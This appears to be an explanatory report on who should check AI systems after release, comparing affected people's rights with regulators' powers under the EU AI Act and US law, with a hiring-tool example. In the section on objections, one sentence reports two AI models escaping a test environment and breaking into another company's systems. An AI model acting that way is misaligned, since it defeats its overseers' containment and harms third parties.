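# Who should check AI systems after release: affected people or regulators, and with what powers

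## What it means to check an AI system after release

Checking an AI system after release means examining how it behaves in use and correcting what has gone wrong. The company that built the system does some of this work. People affected by the system can also do it, through complaints, appeals, data requests and lawsuits, as can public authorities, which can inspect, issue orders and impose fines. Legislators in the European Union and the United States have given affected people and public authorities some powers and withheld others, and there is no agreement on which of the two should do most of the checking.

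A hiring decision shows how the positions of affected people and regulators differ. A 52-year-old woman applies for a job in the accounts department of an insurance firm. The firm receives 900 applications and uses software bought from another company to score and rank them. A recruiter reads the top 40. The software ranks her 310th, so nobody reads her application, and two days later she receives a rejection email that doesn't mention the software.

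She cannot learn from the email that a tool scored her, which lines of her CV counted against her, or whether applicants of her age usually rank low. She can write to the firm, complain to an authority or go to court, but she would be acting on a guess. A regulator has never heard of her and may not know that the firm uses the tool. But once it opens an inquiry, it can demand the tool's documentation and test data, and it can eventually force the company to change the tool for everyone.

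Disputes over AI hiring tools have already reached American courts. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a man who alleges that companies using Workday's screening tools rejected him more than 100 times is suing Workday for discrimination (HR Dive, 2026). Workday denies the allegations and says that it does not train its tools to use, or even identify, race, age or disability. In January 2026, job applicants sued another vendor, Eightfold AI, over disclosure rather than bias. According to National Law Review's *AI Hiring Under Fire* (2026), they allege that Eightfold scored people from zero to five and discarded the low-ranked ones before any human looked at them, without making the disclosures that federal law requires for reports on job candidates.

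### Why testing before release is not enough

A company can test a hiring tool thoroughly before selling it and still not know how it will behave at the firm that buys it. *Safe beyond sale* (Stein and Dunlop, 2024), an article for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, points out that a system's performance may change when someone uses it in a new context or connects it to other tools, such as a web browser. For example, a tool that ranks applicants well for sales jobs may do so badly for nursing jobs. Nobody can foresee every use of a system, or every result of two AI systems interacting.

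The system also changes after release. Providers issue new versions, and buyers make their own adjustments. A business may fine-tune a model by training it further on the business's own data. NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, notes in *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024) that fine-tuning can reduce or increase the original model's dangers. Because of such changes, a test report may no longer describe the version in use within months.

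Some failures are too small to detect at any one workplace. Suppose a hiring tool treats applicants over 50 slightly worse, so that 8% of them get an interview when 10% should. An employer with thirty such applicants would interview two or three of them instead of three, which could easily look like chance. Across 100,000 applications from people over 50 at hundreds of employers, the same fault would mean 2,000 fewer interviews. Because many employers buy the same product, the fault can also affect the same person each time they apply for a job at one of them.

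Testing before release is still useful, though it can only cover the conditions that the testers thought of. NTIA also held that some systems should not be used until independent evaluators have examined them.

### Who is involved, and who holds the evidence

*Article 3* of the EU AI Act, the Union's general law on AI, defines a provider as a person or body that develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. It defines a deployer as a person or body that uses a system under its own authority, other than for private purposes. In the example, the software company is the provider and the insurance firm is the deployer. American documents usually call the provider a developer.

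A user is a person who operates the system or talks to it directly, here the recruiter. The applicant is an affected person, someone whose life the system touches, whether or not she used it or knows of it. Article 3 defines neither term, although a passage in the Act's preamble, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 13*, recognises that a system may affect people other than its deployer. The same individual can be both user and affected person. EURES's *Jobseekers know your rights in the age of AI hiring* (2026), guidance from the EU's network of employment services, describes a candidate in Vienna who was repeatedly interrupted by an AI interviewer and whose interview transcript contained errors. Unlike the woman in 310th place, that candidate could see the system going wrong.

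A regulator is a public authority with legal powers to supervise AI systems, such as a data protection authority or a consumer agency. Under the AI Act, it may be a market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act for systems already on the market.

The two companies hold nearly all the evidence about the rejection. The provider has the design documents, the training and test data, and the source code; NTIA describes developers as having "privileged knowledge". The insurance firm has the applications, the scores and the record of what its recruiter did with them. It also knows the setting, which is why the Act's Recital 93, in a copy published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, describes deployers as best placed to spot risks that nobody foresaw during development. But the provider may never learn who got the job, and the firm may not know how the tool weighs a career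 break. If the tool runs on a general-purpose model from a third company, that company also holds part of the evidence.

To check the system, the applicant has only her CV and an email, and the regulator starts with less. Stein and Dunlop name the imbalance of information between AI companies, public bodies and civil society as one of the main reasons monitoring after release falls short.

### The five powers

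Five powers determine what the applicant and the regulator can each do about the rejection: to learn that AI was used, to see evidence, to challenge a result, to order a change, and to obtain compensation.

Much of the European version of these powers has yet to take effect for hiring tools. The Act reserves its heaviest duties for systems that it classes as high-risk. McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight* reports that the Commission's draft guidelines put tools that score, rank or shortlist candidates in that class. DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* adds that a tool can belong there even if a recruiter formally takes the final decision. But an amending law of July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, moved the start of the duties for such tools from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Tools already on the market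 by then stay exempt unless their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. At the end of August 2026, EURES was still giving jobseekers the old start date.

An applicant who does not know about a tool cannot ask about it, so every other power depends on the power to learn that it is being used. The European Commission's text of *Article 26* requires deployers to tell people when a high-risk system of this type makes or helps make decisions about them. This requirement starts in December 2027, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26* confirms. The United States has no general federal rule like this, though New York City requires employers to notify candidates. The Eightfold plaintiffs are seeking the same result under an older statute, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which governs companies that compile reports on individuals.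 Eightfold responds that it makes software for employers' internal use and is not such a company, according to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026).

A regulator finds out in other ways. Article 26 also requires deployers to report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority, and the Act's definition of these includes breaches of EU law protecting fundamental rights. A firm would therefore have to report unlawful discrimination in hiring, if it recognises it.

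An affected person can get much less evidence about an AI system than a regulator can. *Article 86*, as published by the European Commission, entitles an applicant to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part the system played and of the main elements of the decision. The decision must affect her significantly, and in a way that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The amending law did not postpone Article 86, but the article applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that classify them do not start until December 2027, so an applicant would struggle to rely on it today. Even if she could, she would learn about her own case but not how the tool ranked other people. The Eightfold plaintiffs say they had less. According to Fortune (2026), they complain that applicants could neither view nor correct the information about them.

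A market surveillance authority has much broader audit access, the term for what a checker may examine (outputs only, records and documents, or the model itself). Under the European Commission's text of *Article 74*, providers must give it full access to the documentation and the training, validation and testing data that its tasks require. It can also obtain the source code on a reasoned request, if the code is necessary to judge whether the system complies and if tests based on the data and documents have been exhausted or proved insufficient. The amending law also lets equality bodies and other authorities that protect fundamental rights obtain documents through the market surveillance authority.

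Contestation means challenging an AI-influenced decision and seeking its correction. EURES lists a right to ask that a human review the hiring decision. The AI Act adds a right to complain. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 85*, anyone with grounds to suspect an infringement may go to the market surveillance authority, which must take the complaint into account in its work. A complaint does not oblige the authority to reopen the applicant's case or the insurance firm to read her CV. In some countries she would not know where to write, since several member states had yet to appoint their authorities in the summer of 2026, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. The regulator can contest the tool's compliance with the Act, but it is not responsible for deciding who deserved an interview.

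The power to order a change belongs almost entirely to regulators. A market surveillance authority can require corrective action, and the Act provides for withdrawing a system from sale or disabling one already in use. For systems it supervises directly, the Commission's AI Office can enforce its orders with fines and with penalties that grow daily until the company complies. The applicant can seek a similar order only from a court, and probably only together with many others.

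The AI Act does not create its own claim for damages. The European Commission's text of *Recital 170* refers instead to the remedies that Union and national law already provide. An applicant needs the earlier powers to use these remedies. According to a manual for businesses from Austria's social ministry, the Sozialministerium (2025), an explanation is often the prerequisite for claiming compensation or taking legal action. The applicant receives nothing from a regulator's fine, because the money that the AI Office collects goes into the Union's general budget.

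American law relies more on the private right of action, a person's right to sue without waiting for a regulator. In the Workday case, the job applicants' central theory is disparate impact, under which a practice that looks neutral can be unlawful if it falls much harder on a protected group. In April 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency for workplace discrimination, to stop enforcing civil rights law on that theory, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. The order did not end the applicants' own suit, and in March 2026 Judge Rita Lin held that job applicants may bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age discrimination statute. In June she also let their claims under California's employment discrimination law proceed, according to Maatman,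 Brown and Underwood's *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*.

The effect of a legal power also depends on who can enforce it. An agency duty is an obligation that an institution has under its own rules and that the affected person cannot enforce, such as an internal policy that a recruiter must reread a sample of low-ranked applications. An affected-person right is one the person can invoke and have a court or authority enforce. The AI Act's notice requirement falls between the two because, although it is binding law, Article 26 words it as the deployer's obligation. Article 86, by contrast, words the explanation as a right of "any affected person".

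### Three jobs called oversight

"Oversight" can mean finding a fault, correcting one person's case or changing the system, and doing one of these does not always achieve the others. A researcher who proves that the tool marks down older applicants has not yet helped any of them. If the applicant persuades the insurance firm to read her CV and gets her interview, the tool still ranks other people of her age the same way. If an authority makes the provider rebuild the tool, next year's applicants benefit, but the job she wanted will have gone to someone else months earlier.

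Notice and evidence mainly help to find faults. Challenge and compensation correct a single case, and only the power to order a change can change the system itself. Much of the argument over who should check AI arises because people have different tasks in mind.

### Where the views divide

Some argue that regulators should be the main checkers, because only a public authority can compel a company to open its records and then change a system for everyone. *Post-Deployment Regulatory Oversight for General-Purpose Large Language Models* takes this view of general-purpose AI in the United States, and proposes adding a layer of oversight, which may require a new agency, to the existing sector regulators. Others would give affected people powers they can enforce themselves, because those people live with the results and should not have to wait for an official to take an interest. Still others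 would have independent auditors do the routine examinations, or would collect many people's complaints about the same system and use the pattern to decide where regulators inspect.

These positions are compatible up to a point, and few people hold any of them in a pure form. They come apart on questions that are largely about facts:

- Who notices harm first: the person it falls on, the company, or an authority that can compare many cases?
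- Who can get at the evidence inside a system, and how much of it does a checker need?
- Do complaints to regulators lead to action?
- What happens to complaint systems once AI tools can write and file a complaint in seconds?
- Do people use the rights they hold, or do cost and delay put them off?
- Which harms can no individual see, however strong that individual's rights?

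## The case for regulators as the main checkers

People who want regulators to do most of the checking argue that an applicant rejected by an AI system can achieve little alone, because even a successful challenge would settle only her own case. A regulator can investigate without waiting for her to complain, make the company answer its questions, and have the product changed for everyone who later applies through it.

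### What an authority can do that a complainant cannot

Finding out whether a ranking tool marks down older job applicants takes statisticians, engineers and a lot of other people's data. The European Commission's overview *AI Act* gives as one reason for the law that often nobody can find out why an AI system reached a decision, which makes it hard to tell whether someone was unfairly disadvantaged in a job application. An applicant would have to hire experts for a single case, while an authority can use the same staff to check other tools. The Act requires member states to give their authorities enough permanent staff who understand AI, data protection, cybersecurity and fundamental rights, according to the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

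Authorities can also legally compel companies to cooperate. A company can send an applicant a short, polite reply and then stop responding, but it cannot do this to an authority that can inspect its premises, demand its documents and fine it for a misleading answer.

One investigation can also protect people in many places. Under Article 79 of the Act, a company required to correct a system must correct every copy it has supplied in the Union. If the Dutch authority found the fault in the hiring tool, applicants in the other 26 countries would benefit without having complained or heard of the case.

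Supporters' main argument is that regulators can protect people who will never complain. Some do not know that a tool scored them. Others need the goodwill of the employer or benefits office they would be accusing, or are too ill or too busy to pursue a complaint. An authority can open a case on its own initiative, and Article 79 of the EU AI Act requires it to pay particular attention to risks to vulnerable groups. Under Article 82, if a high-risk system complies with the Act but still endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, the authority must require the company to remove the danger, whereas a person who sues generally has to show that somebody broke a rule.

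### Shavell's four factors

Shavell's *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (a 1983 working paper, published in the Journal of Legal Studies in 1984) compares two ways of making firms careful. Under liability, victims sue after the harm, and the prospect of paying gives firms a reason to prevent it. Under regulation, an authority restricts the risky activity directly, whether or not harm has occurred. Shavell identified four factors that decide which works better: who knows more about the risk, whether the firm could pay for all the harm it does, whether anyone would sue, and what each method costs to run.

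A firm usually knows its own business better than an official does. This favours liability, which lets the firm choose its precautions, whereas a less informed official may demand too much or too little. AI providers fit this description because they hold the design documents and test data, but their advantage shrinks after release. The provider of the hiring tool doesn't see how hundreds of employers use it, and an authority that receives reports from many companies may recognise a pattern before any of them does. The case for regulators therefore depends on how good their information is, which helps to explain why so much of the AI Act consists of duties to document and report.

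A firm with €5 million in assets can lose no more than €5 million in lawsuits, whether it causes €5 million of harm or €500 million, so the threat of being sued gives it no added reason to prevent the larger harm. This favours regulating small vendors and the most capable models, because a single disaster caused by such a model could exceed the assets of even a very large company. It matters less when a rich company faces claims from a few thousand job applicants, because it could pay them.

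The threat of lawsuits gives a provider too little reason to fix a fault when few victims can sue successfully. Suppose a fault in the hiring tool costs applicants €10 million a year in lost wages, and the provider could remove it for €1 million. If successful claims recover only a twentieth of the loss, the provider expects to pay €500,000 and saves money by leaving the fault alone. AI strengthens this argument for regulators more than any other, because many victims don't know that a system affected them and few could prove it. Some applicants do sue, as in the case against Workday, but few will have a long run of rejections involving one vendor's tools to use as evidence.

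Liability has few administrative costs until harm occurs, but it is expensive after that. Shavell counts lawyers' fees, the litigants' own time and the running of the courts among its costs. Regulation costs money all the time, including for inspections of firms that have done nothing wrong. These costs favour liability where harm is rare and easy to trace, but they favour regulation where one inquiry into a widely sold tool could replace hundreds of lawsuits, each with its own experts arguing over the same code.

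Shavell concluded that society was broadly right to rely mainly on liability for the typical accident and on direct constraints for serious hazards to health or the environment. AI systems can cause harms that resemble either kind. A slight bias against older applicants, spread across hundreds of employers, resembles pollution because each loss is small and nobody can trace it. A chatbot quoting one customer the wrong refund is closer to a typical accident.

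Shavell's companion model, in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984), shows that regulation alone falls short because the regulator knows too little about the risk, and liability alone falls short because firms may escape suit or be unable to pay. Using both is generally better than using either alone. The economics therefore supports strong regulators for much of AI, but it gives no reason to take away people's right to sue.

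### How the AI Act divides supervision

The Act requires each member state to have at least one market surveillance authority, which must act independently and impartially. Some countries will have several, because the Act gives certain systems to authorities that already know the field. The AI Office supervises general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks and which other companies use to build products. It also supervises some of those products.

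| What needs supervision | Who supervises it |
|---|---|
| A hiring tool built on another company's model | National market surveillance authority |
| A hiring tool from the company that also developed its model | AI Office |
| A general-purpose model | AI Office |
| An AI feature inside a very large online platform or search engine | AI Office |
| A credit-scoring tool that a bank uses for lending | National financial supervisor |
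| AI in a medical device | Normally the authority that already supervises the device |
| High-risk AI used by police or border guards | Data protection authority or an equivalent body |
| AI used by an EU institution | European Data Protection Supervisor |

The insurance firm in the hiring example would have two supervisors. A financial supervisor would check the AI that sets its customers' life insurance premiums. Another authority would check the firm's hiring tool, because hiring is not directly connected with providing financial services.

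The European Union's Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation of July 2026, moved part of this boundary. The AI Office could already monitor a system whose provider had also developed the underlying model. The Omnibus gave the Office sole authority over such systems and extended that authority to systems whose model was developed by another company in the same group, and to AI in the largest platforms and search engines. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) lists Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and Google Search among the services affected.

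National authorities still supervise some systems based on a provider's own model, namely those that belong to regulated products, critical infrastructure or the administration of justice, and certain systems that police forces, border authorities and financial institutions provide. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, guidance from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, confirms that national authorities supervise these systems.

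Four new articles set out how the AI Office works within its wider remit. Article 75a gives it the powers of a market surveillance authority, including inspections, and lets it appoint outside experts and auditors. Under Article 75b, it can accept a company's promises to comply, make them binding and close the case. Article 75c covers findings of non-compliance, fines and daily penalties. Article 75d protects the company's rights of defence and requires the AI Office to publish its decisions, with the names of the parties and any penalty. The new remit and powers have applied since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial intelligence authority governance in Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*.

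One authority, the AI Office, now deals with both a model and the products that its developer builds on it, which appeals to people who favour regulators. But the AI Office is further from the people affected than a national authority is. A national authority that suspects a problem with one of these products can no longer act alone against the provider. It must send the AI Office a reasoned request, and the AI Office has up to four months to state whether it will use its powers. An employer that uses the product remains under national supervision, so a single faulty hiring decision could involve both the AI Office and a national authority.

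### Orders and fines

An authority that has sufficient reason to think a system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights must evaluate it. If the system breaks the Act, the authority orders the company to correct, withdraw or recall it. Withdrawal stops further supply, while a recall returns systems that customers already have to the provider or disables them. The authority sets the deadline, which cannot exceed 15 working days in Osborne Clarke's consolidated text.

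If the company does not comply, the authority can ban or restrict the system in its own country, and it must tell the Commission and the other member states. If nobody objects within three months, the measure counts as justified. If somebody objects, the Commission decides within six months of the notification. If it sides with the authority, every member state must restrict the system. For practices that the Act prohibits, these periods are 30 and 60 days.

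The Commission can also require the provider of a general-purpose model to reduce a serious risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall it. These powers took effect on 2 August 2026. A provider can be fined just for refusing a request for information (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

| Breach | Maximum fine |
|---|---|
| Engaging in a prohibited AI practice | €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover |
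| Breaking most other duties of providers and deployers | €15 million or 3% |
| Giving an authority incorrect, incomplete or misleading information | €7.5 million or 1% |
| Breaches by the provider of a general-purpose model | €15 million or 3% |

The higher figure is normally the limit, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion could pay up to €300 million for breaking an ordinary duty. For small and medium-sized companies, the lower figure is the limit in the first three rows, so a hiring-software firm with a turnover of €20 million could pay at most €600,000 for the same breach. Member states decide how far their own public bodies can be fined, including benefits agencies that use algorithms.

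The AI Office can add a daily penalty when a company resists an investigation, ignores an order or breaks a binding promise. The limit is 5% of average daily income or turnover. For the €10 billion company, the limit would be about €1.4 million a day if based on turnover.

### The reports that regulators depend on

An authority cannot monitor every system, so the Act makes providers do some of the monitoring. Article 72 requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written plan for collecting and analysing data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, and to use that data to check that the system still complies. Where relevant, the provider must also examine how the system interacts with other AI systems. Much of the data would have to come from deployers. The maker of the hiring tool, for example, would need employers to tell it whom they interviewed.

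Article 73 covers serious incidents, which include deaths, serious damage to health, property or the environment, major disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental-rights law. The provider must report as soon as it establishes a link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The outer limits run from the day on which the provider or, where applicable, the deployer learns of the incident:

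- 15 days in the ordinary case;
- 10 days if someone has died;
- two days for a widespread infringement or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

A provider that still lacks the full facts can send an incomplete report first. It must then investigate and correct the problem, and it may not alter the system in a way that could hide the cause until it has told the authorities. The authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of being notified. If the incident involves fundamental rights, it must also inform the bodies that protect them, such as an equality body. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) describes early detection of risks as one aim of the reporting system. The draft guidance appeared on 26 September 2025, after the legal deadline of 2 August for the guidance.

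The duties in Articles 72 and 73 apply only to high-risk systems, but they start before the rules that define those systems. The Omnibus did not postpone the chapter that contains both articles, so artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives a start date of 2 August 2026. The rules that define high-risk systems start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, credit and public benefits, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems in Digital Omnibus on AI* treats the reporting duties as already applicable to product-related systems, which is hard to reconcile with the 2028 date. The maker of the hiring tool therefore has a strong argument that it owes no such report until December 2027, and the exemption for tools already on the market may still apply after that.

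Regulators can already enforce other parts of the Act. The bans on practices such as social scoring have applied since February 2025, and new bans on AI that produces non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material took effect on 2 December 2026. The duties of model providers also apply, although providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Companies have had to follow transparency rules since August 2026, and FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) gives 2 December 2026 as the deadline for older systems that generate text, images, audio or video to comply with the rule on marking their output. These rules would not help an authority much with a tool that ranks older applicants too low, so for now the authority would have to rely on discrimination and data protection law.

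### The American version

The United States has no general AI regulator, but its government has shown how quickly a public authority can act. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls, the rules on what companies may supply to foreigners, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The models returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An executive order that same month called for a "voluntary framework" giving the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and said it imposed no licensing requirement. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the result is a licensing system in practice.

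Export controls removed two leading products from the market faster than any complaint or lawsuit could be expected to. But the episode is an awkward precedent for supporters of regulators, because export controls are not a system for checking AI after release and give affected people no way to request the same protection. By early November the administration was still refusing to release information about its testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

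Members of Congress have proposed a more regular arrangement. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three proposals for frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, none of which had become law by 4 December 2026. All three would create a regulator inside the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. All would leave stronger state laws in place. They differ in how the regulator would work:

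- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

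The SAFE AI Act comes closest to the combination Shavell recommended, because it would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. All three proposals concern the most capable models, so a regulator based on them would do little to oversee a specialised tool that ranks job applicants.

### Objections and replies

Regulators have too few staff. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the AI Office unit responsible for evaluating models had 36 staff when its powers took effect. Days earlier, OpenAI had confirmed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Capacity also varies between countries, and EU legislators cited delays in setting up national authorities as a reason for postponing the rules for high-risk systems.

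Supporters reply that 36 is the size of one unit, and that it does not work alone. The AI Office can appoint outside experts, ask national authorities to investigate on its behalf and recover its costs from companies that break the rules. The Omnibus also states that the office must receive adequate resources, but "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", so the money still depends on the annual budget. Fines, like lawsuits, deter less when companies are unlikely to face them, which weakens supporters' further argument that large fines make frequent inspections unnecessary. A €300 million fine with a one-in-a-hundred chance of being imposed has an expected cost of €3 million to a company deciding whether to repair a fault. A small team may be enough for the handful of companies that build leading models, but it could not cover the thousands of employers, banks and public agencies that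 use AI. For those, the staffing of national authorities matters far more.

A regulator that depends on companies for its knowledge may come to see problems as they do, which is a form of capture. The new procedure creates opportunities for this because the AI Office can hold a "structured dialogue" with a company before ordering anything, accept its promises and close the case. The company also has a right to see the file. Articles 75a to 75d give no comparable role to the person who complained, although the Act requires the European Data Protection Supervisor to involve complainants closely when it considers fining an EU institution.

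The safeguards against a bad settlement mostly operate after the deal. The AI Office must publish its decisions, and it can reopen a case if the company breaks its promises or gave misleading information. A separate panel of scientists, who must be independent of AI providers and declare their interests publicly, can alert the office to dangerous models. The Commission has also tried to stop companies from escaping penalties through delay. Under draft rules that Rijo describes, six kinds of investigative step would each restart the five-year limit on fines, up to a maximum of ten years. These measures make a bad settlement easier to notice, but they don't give the affected person any means of overturning it.

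A government that controls a regulator can tell it whom to pursue or leave alone. The three congressional proposals would put the new regulator in the department that ordered Anthropic's withdrawal. In Europe, the AI Office is part of the Commission, which also runs programmes to promote investment in AI. Supporters answer that elected governments should set priorities for public enforcement, and that courts can restrain abuses. For instance, the Court of Justice of the European Union can cancel, reduce or increase the AI Office's fines. The Commission must report by August 2029 on whether the Union needs a separate agency.

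Courts are better at stopping a regulator that goes too far than at making an inactive one act. After President Trump's order on disparate impact, the federal agencies' expertise and legal powers did not help applicants with such claims, who had to rely on their own lawsuits.

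## The case for giving affected people powers of their own

A regulator can decline a case, and a government can tell it to decline a whole category of cases. Supporters of giving affected people enforceable powers therefore argue that a rejected insurance applicant should be able to demand reasons, a second look and compensation from the insurer even if no official takes up her case.

She also knows things that an inspector does not. If the tool misread her Portuguese accountancy qualification as a school certificate, she would spot the mistake as soon as she saw it, whereas an inspector going through 900 applications would have no reason to question that line. She has more reason than anyone else to pursue it, too. An authority that ranks cases by the number of people harmed would give one lost interview low priority, but that interview may be worth a year's salary to her.

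An affected person knows only her own case, so she cannot tell whether the tool misreads every Portuguese certificate or only hers. The argument about discretion is stronger, because an agency can stop carrying out a duty when its priorities change, whereas a right held by affected people lasts until the law changes. That is why the Workday suit could continue without the federal agencies.

### The argument from legitimacy

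In *Republicanism* (1997), the philosopher Philip Pettit defines freedom as the absence of domination. One person dominates another if they can interfere in the other's life at will, even if they never do. A slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the kindness could end at any time. On this view, people who live under a power must be able to challenge its decisions before someone impartial. The insurance firm's managers dominate applicants even if they usually reread a CV when asked politely, because they can refuse.

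In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) uses Pettit's idea to argue that people need ways to challenge AI-backed decisions, but relies more on a second notion of legitimacy, in which power is legitimate when the people subject to it believe it is exercised rightfully. Abiri draws on research by the psychologist Tom Tyler, who found that people accept unfavourable decisions more readily when they have had a say, been treated neutrally and with respect, and been given reasons they understand. Accuracy alone does not produce that acceptance. Social media companies let far more people publish, but the public still questioned why a few firms should set the rules of speech.

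Abiri asks for a way to object that people can find and use, an impartial reviewer who works to a published timetable and can see the record, and remedies that correct the decision and, where necessary, the rule behind it. A private firm could set up a separate appeals unit, with an ombudsman, tribunal or regulator above it.

Tyler's findings are evidence of what people will accept, but people may accept policies that Pettit would not call legitimate. For example, Abiri cites survey research in China by Fu, Xu and Zhang (2021), who found that legal form alone made policies, including online censorship, more acceptable to respondents, even without independent courts. A company could likewise satisfy applicants with a courteous appeals process that never reverses a decision, so Abiri insists that a review must be more than theatre. By Pettit's argument, the applicant is owed a real review even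 if she would settle for less.

Neither argument rules out strong regulators, and Abiri also wants public institutions to write the rules for important AI systems. But a regulator cannot fully meet Pettit's demand, because an applicant who must wait for an official to act depends on the official instead of the firm.

### A right to contest

*The Right to Contest AI* (Kaminski and Urban, 2021) argues that people should have a legal right to challenge AI decisions about them, in addition to the system-wide measures, such as audits and impact assessments, that American proposals had concentrated on. Its model is due process, the constitutional principle that the government must treat people fairly before it takes something from them. The American constitution often requires that people be able to contest government decisions about them (Landau, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024). It gives them no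 such protection against private employers or insurers, so a right to contest those companies' decisions would need a statute.

Kaminski and Urban studied four existing ways of contesting decisions, which differ in how precisely the law sets out the procedure and in whether it also defines what the person is entitled to:

- Under the US Fair Credit Billing Act, a cardholder can dispute a charge in writing within 60 days. The statute lists the errors that count, and the card company generally cannot collect the disputed amount while it investigates.
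- The US Digital Millennium Copyright Act lays down steps for removing material from a website after a copyright complaint, and for restoring it if the person who posted it objects.
- The EU's "right to be forgotten" entitles people to have some search results about them removed, but leaves the search company to weigh each request against the public interest.
- The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to contest certain automated decisions, with little detail on how a review should work or when the person should win.

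The GDPR's version of this right protects the applicant least, since the firm could review her case and repeat its answer. A right modelled on credit card disputes would list errors such as a misread qualification and set a deadline for correcting them. That would still not fully solve her problem, because a card company can suspend a disputed charge for two months, but an employer will rarely keep a job open that long.

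### Notice

The AI Act's notice rule for hiring tools does not start until December 2027, but two other European rules already apply. One has, since 2 August 2026, required providers of AI systems that interact directly with people to make sure those people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious, according to *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Goodwin. This protects a candidate interviewed by an AI, but not an applicant whose CV is ranked by a tool she never sees.

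The GDPR could help her more. It requires organisations to tell people about solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects, and to give meaningful information about the logic involved. The insurance firm would probably answer that a recruiter, not the software, makes its decisions. Whether that defence works depends on how courts read Article 22.

### An explanation under Article 86

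The right to an explanation in Article 86 of the AI Act also covers decisions in which a human took part. In the European Commission's current text, it applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a system listed in Annex III, which covers high-risk uses such as hiring, credit and public benefits. Article 86 excludes systems for critical infrastructure, although they are on that list. A rejected applicant can request an explanation from the firm without starting legal proceedings. She decides whether she considers the decision harmful, so the firm cannot refuse simply because it thinks the rejection did her no harm.

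The right to explanation in Article 86 of the AI Act has two exceptions. EU law, or national law that complies with it, can exempt particular uses of AI from the right or restrict how it applies to them. Article 86 also does not apply where other EU law, mostly the GDPR, already provides the same right. AlgoSoc's *On the relative importance of the AI Act right to explanation* (2024), an opinion piece from a Dutch research programme, concludes that Article 86 matters mainly for partly automated decisions and for systems that use no personal data.

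The same piece warns that a provider can argue that a system on the Annex III list is not high-risk, for example because it only performs a narrow procedural task or does preparatory work for a human assessment. If that argument succeeds, people affected by the system's decisions have no right to an explanation under Article 86. The maker of the hiring tool should find this hard to argue, because the Act always treats a listed system as high-risk if it profiles people, and scoring applicants on their likely performance at work is profiling.

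The right will have no practical effect for hiring tools until the high-risk rules start in December 2027. The Commission had warned member states that a postponement would have this result, in slides that appear in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII* (2025).

Some applicants may have to wait longer. The preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* explains that the exemption for older systems depends on when the first unit of a type and model reached the market. If a provider sells its tool to one employer in November 2027, it can sell the same design to others in 2029 without meeting the high-risk requirements. The exemption covers operators, including deployers, so those employers could argue that they owe no explanations either.

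The Act does not define the "main elements" of a decision. The firm might truthfully write that the software assessed how well each application matched the vacancy and that other candidates matched it better, without mentioning the applicant's misread qualification. In its position paper *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), the European consumer federation BEUC asks for guidelines to prevent such answers. It wants explanations to cover the data used and how the system reached its result, in enough detail for people to recognise a breach of the law. It also wants a firm that refuses an explanation to give reasons within a short, fixed time.

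The employer may not have those details. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) traces the information from the developer of a general-purpose model to the company that builds a hiring tool on it, then to the employer and finally to the applicant. If the model's developer leaves something out, everyone further along the chain lacks it.

Even a good explanation may not be enough to win a legal challenge. Stewart (2026) analysed 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions and found that people without access to the evidence almost never succeeded. Somebody who learns that their risk score was 0.73 still cannot check the score or test what would have changed it. The sample includes only legal cases, so it cannot show how often a simple explanation leads a firm to correct a mistake without litigation. Still, the findings suggest that Article 86 will help an applicant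 who spots an obvious factual error more than one who suspects age bias.

### Human review and the SCHUFA judgment

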